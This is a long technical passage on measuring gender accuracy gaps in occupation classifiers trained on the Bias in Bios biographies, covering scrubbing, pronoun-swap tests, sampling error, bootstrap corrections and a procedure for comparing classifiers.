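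One of their experiments shows why both are useful. They trained a classifier on top of the language model RoBERTa, which they left unchanged. They balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation in the training data either by repeating biographies of the less common gender (oversampling) or by discarding biographies of the more common one (subsampling). The table gives averages over five training runs, with the sums divided by 28 to give the average absolute gap.

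| Training data | Sum of absolute gaps | Average absolute gap (points) | Correlation with women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.088 | 11.0 | 0.84 |
| Oversampled | 1.545 | 5.5 | 0.44 |
| Subsampled | 1.621 | 5.8 | 0.16 |

Oversampling and subsampling both roughly halved the gaps, and the small difference between the summed gaps is within the variation from run to run. But the gaps were still moderately correlated with women's share of the occupation after oversampling, and hardly correlated with it after subsampling. The average absolute gap doesn't show this difference, which gives a recruiter worried about compounding some reason to prefer subsampling.

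The correlation can also rank methods differently from the RMS gap. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods for removing gender information from the numerical representation of a biography. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020, removes one direction after another until a simple classifier can no longer detect gender. Mean projection removes the direction that joins the average male biography to the average female one, in this experiment once for each occupation. For biographies represented by averaged word embeddings, mean projection left the smaller RMS gap (9.2 points against 10.3), but INLP left the lower correlation (0.49 against 0.52). Both methods substantially reduced the starting values of 17.2 points and 0.89, and the differences between their results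 are small.

One figure in the same comparison is almost certainly an error. For biographies represented by the words they contain, Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that mean projection cut the RMS gap from 18.2 points to 0.1. An RMS gap of 0.1 points across 28 occupations would require every gap to be smaller than 0.53 points, but a single prediction changes the accuracy on female rappers by about three points.

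Haghighatkhah and colleagues justify the correlation by pointing out that the same change matters more in some occupations than in others. They consider a drop in women's share from 20% to 15% worse than one from 48% to 43%. The number of women per man does fall more in the first case, by 29% compared with 18%. But r doesn't measure this loss, because r would be the same if all the gaps were a tenth of the size.

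A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a classifier widens imbalances. Suppose women make up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of four occupations, and the signed gaps are −12, −11, −10 and −9 points. The correlation is 1, but the classifier is less accurate on women in all four occupations, so it widens the imbalance in the first two and reduces women's majority in the other two. This can happen because the theorem depends on the sign of each gap, and adding a constant to every gap can change the signs without changing the correlation.

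Unlike r, the slope of the line through the gaps reflects their size, so halving every gap halves the slope. If the slope is 0.3, an occupation with ten percentage points more women tends to have a gap three points more favourable to women. De-Arteaga and colleagues needed such a line for their simulation, but they published the correlations rather than the slopes. Like r, the slope doesn't change when all the gaps shift by the same amount, so it has to be read alongside the signed average of the gaps.

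The most useful results a paper can publish are the accuracy on women, the accuracy on men and the number of each in the test set, listed for every occupation. With 28 occupations this takes half a page, and readers can calculate any summary they need from it. If there is room for only two numbers, the average absolute gap is better paired with the correlation than with the RMS gap, because neither the average absolute gap nor the RMS gap shows the direction of the gaps.

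## What a gender-agnostic model should show

Zhao and colleagues justify treating the average absolute gap as a measure of bias in one sentence: "A gender-agnostic model should have similar performance in each group." Bansal and colleagues repeat it word for word. Neither paper defines "gender-agnostic", which has at least three possible meanings. Only one of them guarantees equal accuracy.

| Meaning | What it requires | Are the true gaps always zero? |
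|---|---|---|
| Blind | The classifier never receives the names, pronouns and titles that state a person's gender | No |
| Swap-invariant | The prediction stays the same when "she" becomes "he", "Mr" becomes "Ms" and so on | No |
| Independent of gender within each occupation | Among people with the same true occupation, each prediction is equally likely for women and men | Yes |

A true gap is the gap we would find with unlimited test data. Measured gaps also include sampling error, so a classifier usually scores above zero even if all its true gaps are zero.

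A blind classifier is always swap-invariant if the swap changes only words that scrubbing deletes, because both versions of the biography become the same scrubbed text. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studied both properties in classifiers that flag toxic comments. An ordinary classifier of this kind was not swap-invariant, since it rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely.

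Independence within each occupation is the equalized odds standard described earlier, which compares different people. A counterfactual standard instead compares two versions of one biography. Garg and colleagues warn that a text classifier can meet either standard "while completely failing the other".

For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of surgeons whose biographies are mostly about operations, but only 60% of those whose biographies are mostly about research, because it labels some of the researchers as professors. These rates are the same for women and men. If 80% of the male surgeons and 50% of the female surgeons have biographies mostly about operations, the classifier is right about 84% of the men and 75% of the women. The gap is nine points, even though the classifier ignores gender and swapping the pronouns would not change its predictions.

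### The assumption behind the premise

De-Arteaga and colleagues set out what would have to be true for scrubbing to remove the gaps. If X̃ is a scrubbed biography, G the person's gender and Y their occupation, then for every possible text x and every occupation y,

P(X̃ = x | G = woman, Y = y) = P(X̃ = x | G = man, Y = y)

In other words, female surgeons' scrubbed biographies must have the same distribution as male surgeons', and likewise in every other occupation. The proof that this makes the gaps zero is short. A blind classifier f chooses a label from the scrubbed text alone, so its accuracy on the women in an occupation is the total probability of the texts that it labels with that occupation:

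Acc(women, y) = Σ P(X̃ = x | G = woman, Y = y), summed over all texts x with f(x) = y

The accuracy for each gender is the sum of that gender's probabilities over the same texts, so if men and women have equal probabilities for every text, their accuracies are equal.

Without this assumption, the premise fails for some blind classifiers. If some texts are more common among male surgeons than female ones, a classifier that labels only those texts "surgeon" is blind but has a gap. Other blind classifiers would have no gap, such as those that ignore the differences or make no mistakes.

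Bansal and colleagues state the same assumption. They expect equal accuracy because the scrubbed biographies "are indistinguishable in all other ways". They then concede that one should expect unequal accuracy if occupations have "inherent gender connotations", but they still use the score as a measure of bias.

### How much scrubbing leaves behind

If the assumption held, a person's scrubbed biography and occupation would predict their gender no better than the share of women in the occupation does. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this by training and testing the gender classifiers mentioned earlier on equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. Without this balancing, a classifier could do well just by guessing that surgeons are men and nurses are women.

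A classifier that used only which words occur in a biography predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set was large enough to rule out luck, so the assumption is false for these biographies. These figures are lower limits, because a more powerful classifier might find more gender information.

This information could produce a large accuracy gap. On balanced data, the network's 68.2% accuracy means it calls men "male" 36.4 percentage points more often than it calls women "male" (twice 68.2, minus 100). If an occupation classifier recognised people only when the network classified their scrubbed biographies as male, its gap would average 36.4 points over the 21 occupations. Actual gaps are much smaller, but scrubbing the biographies does little to limit them.

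The words that most helped the network predict gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Deleting these five wouldn't solve the problem, because many other words are correlated with gender and removing them all would destroy the biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still give away their gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses a similar test, measuring how accurately a model can predict gender from original and scrubbed biographies combined with other CV data.

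The occupation classifiers' results also contradict the premise. Scrubbing reduced the gaps with little effect on overall accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations, and the gaps still correlated with women's share of each occupation (0.71 to 0.74, as given earlier). The scores of about seven points from Zhao and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues also come from scrubbed biographies, so those classifiers had no explicit gender indicators to use except any that the scrubbing missed. Bansal and colleagues measured 7.56 on the biographies they had translated into Bengali, which uses the same pronoun for men and women.

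A classifier trained on scrubbed biographies is blind to gender only if the biographies it later processes are scrubbed too. De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unscrubbed biographies to a network whose training data didn't include the word "she". This network gave the word much more weight than a network trained on unscrubbed biographies did. The researchers attribute this to word embeddings, which already placed "she" close to other words associated with women. A company that scrubs its training data but not its candidates' biographies might therefore make its classifier rely more on gender.

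### What changes when the pronouns are swapped

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested for swap invariance, using classifiers trained on unscrubbed biographies. They removed the first names from the test biographies, replaced the other gender indicators with their opposites, and counted how many predictions changed:

| Classifier | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Based on which words occur | 5.5% |
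| Based on averaged word embeddings | 12.2% |
| Neural network | 4.6% |

All three classifiers change some predictions when the pronouns are swapped, and some of the changes follow familiar stereotypes. The word-based classifier labelled some female rappers "model" until their pronouns were changed to male, and some male paralegals "attorney" until their pronouns were changed to female. The paper reports these cases as 14.7% and 7.1% of the biographies that the classifier got right only after the swap. That description can't be correct, because such shares would have to add up to 100% over the 27 possible wrong labels for any occupation. No wrong label for male yoga teachers has a share above 3.3%, so their total could reach only about 90%. The figures may instead be shares of everyone of that gender in the occupation, in which case 14.7% is about five of the 34 or so female rappers in the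 test set.

The swap shows how the classifier would label the same biography with different pronouns, but not how it would label the person if they were of the other gender, since they might have had a different career and described it differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this second question more interesting, but impossible to answer without changing everything else correlated with gender.

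Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, tried to change more than the pronouns by editing the list of numbers with which the language model BERT represents a biography. They separated out the part of this representation from which a simple classifier can predict gender, and replaced it with the values typical of an otherwise identical biography of someone of the other gender. This reproduced eight of the ten most common confusions that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found by swapping words, so the two methods agree on the overall pattern.

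The method is less reliable for individual people. The researchers tested it on artificial sentences about people's moods, where they could change the gender in the text itself. Altering the representation led to the same prediction as altering the text 83% of the time. This fell to 72% when gender and mood were strongly correlated in the training data, as gender and occupation are in the biographies.

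Under some conditions, equal error rates would show whether a classifier would treat a person the same if their gender were different. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) proved that a classifier would treat each person the same if they belonged to the other group exactly when it satisfies equalized odds, provided that group and label are correlated only because both affected who was selected for the data. That condition is implausible for occupations, because gender affects which careers people enter, and surgeons are mostly men in the world as well as in the data.

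### Observed gaps and swapped gaps

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) makes the most direct comparison, measuring two gaps for each occupation. The observed gap is the usual one, women's accuracy minus men's. The swapped gap is the classifier's accuracy when all the biographies, men's and women's, are given female pronouns and titles, minus its accuracy when they are all given male ones. The paper measures both gaps for BERT and ALBERT, a related language model, after training each to classify unscrubbed biographies.

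The swapped gap was closer to zero in nearly every occupation. The table gives root-mean-square gaps over the 28 occupations, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs, and also shows what happened when Chen and colleagues changed the training data.

| Training data | BERT, observed | BERT, swapped | ALBERT, observed | ALBERT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.47 | 1.46 | 7.85 | 2.57 |
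| With a swapped copy of each biography | 6.49 | 0.14 | 7.27 | 0.21 |
| Subsampled | 5.26 | 0.60 | 5.60 | 0.53 |
| Reweighted | 4.63 | 0.38 | 4.27 | 0.39 |
| Reweighted, with swapped copies | 4.60 | 0.15 | 4.30 | 0.14 |

Adding a copy of each biography with the pronouns and titles swapped made both models almost swap-invariant, but reduced the observed gaps only slightly, by less than the spread between training runs. So a model can pass the swap test almost perfectly and still have most of its original gap.

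The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, for two reasons. The observed gap comes from comparing different people, so it contains more sampling error than the swapped gap, which comes from comparing two versions of the same biography. Chen and colleagues also left first names unchanged, so a swapped biography could call Nancy "he". If the model responds to names as well as pronouns, the swapped gap understates its use of explicit gender indicators.

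They also tested a simpler classifier that gives each word a weight for each occupation. When they set the weights of the pronouns and titles to zero, the swapped gap necessarily became zero in every occupation, but most occupations still had an observed gap. First names could explain part of that gap, but not the gaps that De-Arteaga and colleagues found after deleting names.

With its original weights, the simpler classifier had observed and swapped gaps in opposite directions for seven occupations. These are the three largest disagreements:

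| Occupation | Observed gap (points) | Swapped gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 | +0.8 |
| Physician | +10.5 | −0.5 |
| Pastor | +1.3 | −8.8 |

The classifier was slightly more accurate on female pastors than on male ones, although female pronouns made it much less likely to recognise a pastor. The rest of the women's biographies must have made up for the pronouns by adding roughly ten points of accuracy. Someone looking only at the observed gap would conclude that gender hardly mattered for pastors.

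### Why a score of zero proves little

A classifier that predicts "professor" for everyone has an accuracy gap of zero in every occupation, because it is right about every professor and wrong about everyone else, whatever their gender. It is also gender-agnostic in all three senses, but it ignores the biographies and is right about only 30% of people. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction always satisfies equalized odds. Accuracy can also be equally poor for men and women in less extreme cases.

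A classifier can also use gender and still have no accuracy gap. Hardt and colleagues propose using gender to close such gaps, by setting a different threshold for each group. In the earlier surgeon example, the classifier correctly labelled 84% of the male surgeons and 75% of the female surgeons. If it required a lower score before labelling a woman a surgeon, it could reach 84% for women as well. This would close the gap by using gender, so swapping the pronouns would change the label of anyone whose score fell between the two thresholds.

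This can happen unintentionally, as the result for pastors shows. De-Arteaga and colleagues found another sign of it in their neural network, which gave some weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no gap. They suggest the network may use gender to distinguish similar occupations with different gender balances, such as physician and surgeon. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) found that even classifiers that met fairness targets for men and women as groups favoured biographies written in a more typically masculine way when predicting male-dominated occupations.

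### Two explanations for the remaining gap

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the differences that remain between men's and women's biographies after gender indicators are removed may come from specialisation or self-description. Female surgeons may work in different fields from male surgeons, or describe the same work differently. The paper cites a study of LinkedIn which found that women described their accomplishments more modestly than men. If women's biographies contain less evidence of their occupation, a careful reader who didn't know anyone's gender would still misjudge women's occupations more often than men's.

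The classifier may instead have learned to use other words as proxies for gender. Most nurses in the training data are women, so "husband" could count as evidence for "nurse" although it doesn't describe anyone's work. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network gave more weight to "women" when it was trained on scrubbed biographies, and took this as evidence that the word had become a proxy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the weights in each biography add up to one, so deleting "she" and "her" tends to raise the weights of the remaining words. "Women" can also refer to a physician's patients, in which case the word is relevant to her occupation.

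We can't determine which explanation is right from the average absolute gap, or from any other measure based only on occupations, genders and predictions. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two imaginary populations. Each has two groups of equal size, A and B, and a score that predicts who will repay a loan. In both, 88% of group A and 12% of group B would repay.

- In one population, the score is a relevant measurement plus one point for belonging to group A, or minus one for belonging to group B. The measurement averages 1 among people who would repay and −1 among those who would not, in both groups.
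- In the other, the score is a single relevant trait, such as income, and group membership has no further effect on who repays. Group A simply has more of the trait.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that groups, repayments and scores have the same joint distribution in both populations. Among the people who would repay, the score averages 2 in group A and 0 in group B, so a lender who accepts everyone with a score above zero accepts 97.7% of them in group A and 50% in group B. The gap is 47.7 percentage points in both populations, although only one of the scores uses group membership.

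*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) uses this result to argue that tests of discrimination need assumptions about cause and effect. If the gap disappeared when comparing men and women with the same specialisation, that would support the first explanation. But *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves that this kind of comparison isn't always conclusive. It gives two cases with identical observable data, including the legitimate feature, where the protected characteristic influences the prediction in only one.

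Experiments can go further, because we can change a classifier's input or training data and run it again. The simplest experiment would replace suspected proxies for gender in the scrubbed biographies, for example turning "husband" and "wife" into "spouse". If that changed the predicted occupations, the classifier would be using words that have nothing to do with the work. However, this tests only the words that somebody has thought of.

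Retraining the classifier on reweighted biographies can test for gender proxies without a list of them. Biographies of the rarer gender in each occupation count for more in training, so that women have the same weighted share of every occupation. Gender then no longer helps to predict occupation, so learning proxies for it does little to improve the classifier's accuracy in training. The test biographies stay the same, so any real differences between men's and women's texts remain.

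The best comparison in Chen and colleagues' results is between the two versions with swapped copies, since neither uses pronouns much. Reweighting reduced BERT's observed gap from 6.49 to 4.60 points and ALBERT's from 7.27 to 4.30. Proxies, including first names, probably explain part of that reduction. But reweighting also gives more weight to the few female surgeons in the training data, so the classifier may simply have learned to recognise their specialisations. The remaining four to five points could come from real differences, remaining proxies or sampling error.

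Asking people to identify the occupations from the scrubbed biographies would also help. If they missed the same female surgeons as the classifier, the texts probably lack the necessary information. Chen and colleagues noticed that even people struggle with some biographies once the opening sentence is gone, so they kept that sentence and masked only the job title. Their BERT classifier identified 95.6% of people's occupations correctly, with a root-mean-square gap of 7.5 points. The BERT classifier in *MABEL* identified 84% correctly, with a gap of 14.4 points. The two papers used different copies of the data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that missing information causes some of the gap.

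A female surgeon whom the classifier misses won't appear in a hospital's search, whatever caused the error. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Retraining on balanced data can make the classifier rely less on proxies for gender, but if the classifier lacks information, the remedy is fuller biographies or different thresholds for men and women.

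## How large a gap chance alone produces

The average absolute gap is above zero in almost any test set, even if the classifier is equally accurate on men and women in every occupation. A test set is only a sample of people, so the accuracy measured for each gender is slightly too high or too low by chance. Suppose the true gap for surgeons is zero and two test sets give gaps of +6 and −6 points. Those gaps average to the true value of zero, but their absolute values average six points because errors in opposite directions can't cancel without their signs.

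The chance level is the average absolute gap that sampling error alone would produce. It depends mainly on how many women and men the test set has in each occupation.

### The chance level for one occupation

Let p be the classifier's true accuracy on both genders in one occupation. From one test set to another, the measured accuracy on women has a variance of p(1 − p)/n_women, where n_women is the number of women, and the same formula holds for men. The two groups are different people, so the variances add, and the measured gap has a standard deviation of

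σ = √[p(1 − p)(1/n_women + 1/n_men)]

If the gap follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, we get the average of its absolute value by integrating over the positive half and doubling:

2 ∫ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx, from 0 to ∞ = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

The chance level for one occupation is therefore about

0.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n_women + 1/n_men)]

If a classifier is 70% accurate for both women and men, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of 5.2 points with 100 people of each gender, and 7.3 points with 50 of each. Halving this gap takes four times as many people, and reducing it to one point takes about 2,700 of each gender.

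The table applies the formula to a test set containing a quarter of the Bias in Bios biographies, assuming 70% accuracy in every occupation.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Chance level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 13,360 | 16,262 | 0.4 |
| Physician | 5,075 | 5,201 | 0.7 |
| Attorney | 3,133 | 5,046 | 0.8 |
| Teacher | 2,453 | 1,615 | 1.2 |
| Surgeon | 506 | 2,909 | 1.8 |
| Nurse | 4,316 | 435 | 1.8 |
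| Software engineer | 274 | 1,459 | 2.4 |
| Dietitian | 924 | 72 | 4.5 |
| Paralegal | 376 | 67 | 4.8 |
| Rapper | 34 | 319 | 6.6 |

The chance level depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Even with an unlimited number of male rappers, the chance level for rappers would fall only from 6.6 to 6.3 points, because there would still be just 34 women.

The normal approximation works well for groups of this size. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, calculated exact values by summing over every possible combination of results in two groups. When both groups have a true rate of 50%, the exact chance level is 8.93 points for groups of 25 and 100, and 1.99 points for groups of 500 and 2,000. The approximation gives 8.92 and 1.99.

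The formula becomes less accurate for very small groups. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) uses the common rule that a group should be large enough for at least five correct and five wrong predictions on average. That requires 17 people at 70% accuracy and 50 at 90%. With one woman and a very large number of men, the formula gives a gap of 37 points at 70% accuracy, but the true figure is 42.

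### The chance level for the whole score

Averaging over many occupations makes the score steadier, but doesn't bring it closer to zero. Suppose a test set has 100 women and 100 men in each of 28 occupations, and the classifier is truly 70% accurate for both genders in every occupation. Across many such test sets, the mean absolute gap would average 5.2 points, and would fall between 3.7 and 6.6 in about 95% of them. With 50 of each gender per occupation, or 2,800 biographies in total, it would average 7.3 points. That is about the same as ordinary English classifiers score on much larger test sets, even though this classifier has no true gaps.

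Chance alone would produce an average gap of 2.5 points across the ten occupations in the table. These occupations range from very large to very small, so the average for all 28 is probably similar. A score of seven on a test set of this size is far too high to be due to chance alone.

Chance affects the root-mean-square gap more than the average absolute gap because squaring gives more weight to large gaps. For the same ten occupations, sampling error alone would produce a root-mean-square gap of about 4.0 points. Rappers account for 43% of the mean squared gap expected from chance, compared with 26% of the average absolute gap expected from chance.

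It would be a mistake to subtract the chance level from a score and call the rest the true gap. When the true gap is large, luck rarely changes its sign, so errors in the two directions mostly cancel again. For a true gap of size g, the average measured size is

σ√(2/π) · e^(−g²/2σ²) + g[1 − 2Φ(−g/σ)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The excess over g is 0.80σ when g is zero, 0.17σ when g equals σ, and only 0.02σ when g is twice σ. Subtracting the full chance level would therefore remove part of the real gap.

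The chance level also depends on accuracy. With 100 people of each gender, it falls from 5.2 points at 70% accuracy to 3.4 at 90%. On a small test set, a more accurate classifier can therefore get a lower score without treating men and women more equally. For the same reason, a debiasing method that lowers accuracy may raise the score.

### Two hundred classifiers trained on samples

Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, tested how stable the gaps are when there are fewer biographies. They drew 50 random samples from Bias in Bios at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies). Every sample kept the full dataset's proportions of women and men in each occupation. They trained a classifier on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. All 200 classifiers used DistilBERT, a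 smaller version of BERT, with the same settings.

In the samples of 10,000 and 20,000, some gaps changed direction from one sample to another. For surgeons, most of these classifiers were less accurate on women than on men, but some were more accurate on women. *Is a Fairness Metric Score Enough to Assess Discrimination Biases*, a shorter account by Jourdan, Pons and colleagues, plots the surgeons' gaps on an axis from −40 to +30 points.

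Sampling error in the test sets could explain much of this. A sample of 10,000 contained 51 female surgeons, so about 15 were in the test set, along with nearly 90 male surgeons. The classifiers correctly identified only about 30 of these 100 or so. The formula for σ then gives the gap a standard deviation of 13 points. If the true gap were ten points against women, about one test set in five would show a gap in women's favour.

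Jourdan and colleagues report a variance of 0.1 for what appears to be this gap, though they mislabel the measure. The figure is almost certainly a standard deviation, because gaps between −0.4 and 0.3 could have a variance of 0.1 only if nearly all of them were at the two extremes. A standard deviation of 0.1, or ten points, would be close to the calculated 13 points.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of a small test set from those of a small training set, because the two shrank together. Any two of the largest samples, at 120,000 each, had about 31% of their biographies in common, so the differences between them somewhat understate how much results would vary with entirely new data.

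With 120,000 biographies, the gaps were steadier. The classifiers were less accurate on female surgeons than on male surgeons, as the researchers had predicted. For physicians, about half of whom are women, the researchers had expected either no gap or a gap against women, but the classifiers were more accurate on the women.

They also calculated two other gaps for each occupation. Group parity, the same idea as the demographic parity described earlier, compares the share of all women whom the classifier labels "surgeon" with the share of all men. Predictive parity compares the share of women labelled "surgeon" who really are surgeons with the same share for men. All three gaps favoured women among physicians and men among surgeons, but their directions differed for software engineers, poets, architects, attorneys and nurses.

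The measures also gave conflicting results on the effect of neutralising gender indicators. The researchers changed every first name to Camille and made two versions of the data, one with only female pronouns and titles and one with only male. The choice of version made no significant difference. The new classifiers labelled more women as surgeons and physicians than the original ones did. This helped women in both occupations when measured by accuracy within an occupation or by group parity, but helped men when measured by predictive parity.

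The accuracy gap and the predictive parity gap can move in opposite directions because labelling more women as surgeons finds more of the real ones but also produces more false labels. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60 of 100 female surgeons and wrongly labels ten other women as surgeons. It is 60% accurate on female surgeons, and 86% of the women it labels "surgeon" are surgeons. If it instead produces 70 correct labels and 20 false ones, its accuracy rises to 70%, but the share of its "surgeon" labels for women that are correct falls to 78%. Jourdan and colleagues list 14 occupations where the two gaps moved in opposite directions. The disagreement comes from how the gaps are defined, so more data wouldn't resolve it.

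The paper recommends group parity for small samples because it varied least, with a reported figure of 0.01. It varied little partly because the gap itself is small. Surgeons are only about 3% of the people, and their group parity gap was never more than about four points. Even a perfectly accurate classifier can have a group parity gap, and the paper also warns that a metric's stability can't replace its meaning.

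### Correcting for the upward bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common summaries of unequal performance are too high on average. They studied accuracy across many groups, such as ages or languages, but their proof for absolute differences also applies to the average absolute gap. It uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is never less than the absolute value of the average. Writing E for the average over all possible test sets,

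E|measured gap| ≥ |E(measured gap)| = |true gap|

If chance could put the measured gap on either side of zero, the average size of the measured gap is larger than the size of the true gap. In simulations with 5,000 people, all six summaries of the differences between groups that Lum and colleagues tested were too high, and the excess grew as they divided the same people into more groups.

There is no similarly simple correction for absolute values, but there is one for squares. Lum and colleagues estimate the variance in accuracy between groups, and subtract the average squared standard error to remove the part due to sampling. The same reasoning gives a correction for the mean squared gap:

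corrected mean square = (1/K) Σ_y (gap_y² − SE_y²)

SE_y² = a_w(1 − a_w)/(n_women − 1) + a_m(1 − a_m)/(n_men − 1)

Here a_w and a_m are the measured accuracies on women and men in occupation y, and K is the number of occupations. In the earlier example with 640 nurses, surgeons and teachers, the gaps were +20, −20 and +2 points, so the root-mean-square gap was 16.4. Subtracting the average squared standard error, 88, reduces the mean square from 268 to 180 and the root-mean-square gap to 13.4. The corrected mean square can be negative when the gaps are small, and Lum and colleagues' convention would then be to report zero.

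The bootstrap, the usual way to calculate an interval for a score, needs care here. It makes a new test set by drawing people at random from the old one, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It repeats this thousands of times, recalculates the score each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Lum and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, each with a true accuracy of 80%. The true variance between groups was zero, but none of the 1,000 intervals included zero. Applying their correction to each bootstrap score didn't help, because resampling adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the data. When they subtracted both rounds of error, 99.7% of the intervals included the true value. In a second simulation, where the groups' true accuracies differed, 15% of the intervals included the true value with no correction,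 68% with one and 95% with both.

The average absolute gap has the same problem. In the example with 28 occupations, 100 men and 100 women in each, and no true gaps, the score would be about 5.2 points, but the bootstrap scores would centre on about 7.3, so the bootstrap interval could lie entirely above the score.

Correcting the intervals can change a study's conclusions. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences in true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups, but the intervals with both corrections included zero.

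Later work has not found an easy solution for absolute gaps. Ceross and Zhu compared ways of calculating an interval for the change in the average absolute gap when a model is updated. One alternative, the basic bootstrap, reflects the usual interval around the measured value. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, switching to it raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and wrong ones from 3 to 43, while the share of intervals that included the true change fell from 92% to 85%. A more cautious method combines exact intervals for each group's accuracy. In three other tests, its intervals always included the true change but were too wide to support any conclusion.

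### Differences between training runs

These calculations treat the classifier as fixed. Retraining the classifier usually changes the gaps, because random numbers set its initial weights and the order of its training data. Researchers control these numbers with a setting called the seed.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained a small neural network 50 times to predict income from US census data. A measure of its gender gap varied widely between runs, while its overall F1 score varied much less. Most of the variation in the gap came from the order of the training data. When they kept that order fixed and changed only the initial weights, the gap varied far less.

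They explain this by showing that predictions for under-represented groups are less stable, so the last few batches of training data can change them. Instead of repeating the training, they propose measuring how much the gap varies from one pass through the data to the next, which takes less computation. They trained their networks for 300 passes and started measuring after the first 100. Jourdan and colleagues trained their DistilBERT classifiers for only five passes, so this method may not work for such classifiers.

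When a classifier is built on a language model, the random seed used to train that model can also change the measured bias. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT from scratch 25 times and used each version to work out whom pronouns refer to. Accuracy stayed close to 63%, but the correlation between the system's gender bias and the real gender balance of occupations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between training runs.

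Whether this variation matters depends on the claim. A company that uses one classifier needs to know only that classifier's gap. A researcher who claims that a training method reduces bias needs results from several runs. If the claim is about BERT in general, rather than one downloaded copy, the runs should include separately pretrained copies of BERT.

### A procedure for testing and comparing classifiers

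1. For each person in the test set, record their occupation, their gender and whether the classifier was right.
2. Shuffle the gender labels among people in the same occupation and recalculate the average absolute gap. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average of the results is the chance level.
3. Count the shuffles that gave a score at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 10,001. A small result, such as 0.01, is evidence that at least one true gap is not zero.
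4. Calculate bootstrap intervals for the gap in each occupation, keeping its sign and resampling women and men separately.
5. Train the classifier with several seeds, and report the average score and how much it varies.
6. To compare two classifiers, test them on the same biographies. In each bootstrap round, use the same resampled people for both and record the difference between their scores.

Shuffling works because each prediction is either right or wrong, so if accuracy is the same for men and women in an occupation, the gender labels within it are interchangeable. Unlike the formula, shuffling doesn't need a normal approximation or an assumed accuracy.

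Shuffling the gender labels within each occupation is important because shuffling them across the whole test set would make about 45% of rappers women, or about 160 instead of 34. The chance level for rappers would then appear to be 3.9 points instead of 6.6.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, showed how this can produce false alarms. They simulated two groups of 200 people and a classifier that was equally accurate on both. The correct answer was "yes" for 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Shuffling everyone together produced a false alarm in 12.2% of trials instead of the intended 5%. Dividing the difference by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled results reduced the false alarm rate to 4.9%. A basic bootstrap had a false alarm rate of 10.8%. They also describe shuffling separately among people with the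 same correct answer, as in step 2.

The bootstrap is more reliable in step 4 than for the average absolute gap, because signed gaps have no upward bias. It still fails for very small groups. If the classifier is right about all five women in an occupation, every resample will also show 100% accuracy, and the interval will wrongly suggest that there is no uncertainty about the women. An exact binomial interval for their accuracy avoids this. Briscoe and colleagues also suggest checking how unusual a small group's result would be if its true accuracy were the same as a larger group's. They propose smoothing a small group's results with information from other groups to make them more stable, but blending women's results with men's could hide a real gap.

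Using the same biographies for both models in step 6 removes differences due to who happened to be in the test set and usually makes the comparison more precise. In one of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, the variance of the estimated change fell by almost half when the two models made similar predictions and their gaps had the same direction, but rose by half when the gaps had opposite directions.

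The upward biases of the two scores don't necessarily cancel. In another example from Ceross and Zhu, one model has no true gap and the other has a gap of five points, with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. The first model's measured gap is 1.99 points too high on average and the second's only 0.04, so the measured difference averages 3.05 points instead of five. A debiasing method that removed the whole gap would therefore appear to remove only about three points. Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding before the test how large a change would matter.

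When there are several training runs, the comparison in step 6 should resample the runs as well as the people. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT by training on text with swapped pronouns. When they resampled only the training runs, the difference between the methods appeared highly significant (p = 0.005). Resampling only the test examples gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132, so the apparent advantage of one method could easily have been due to chance.

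## How the test set and its labels change the result

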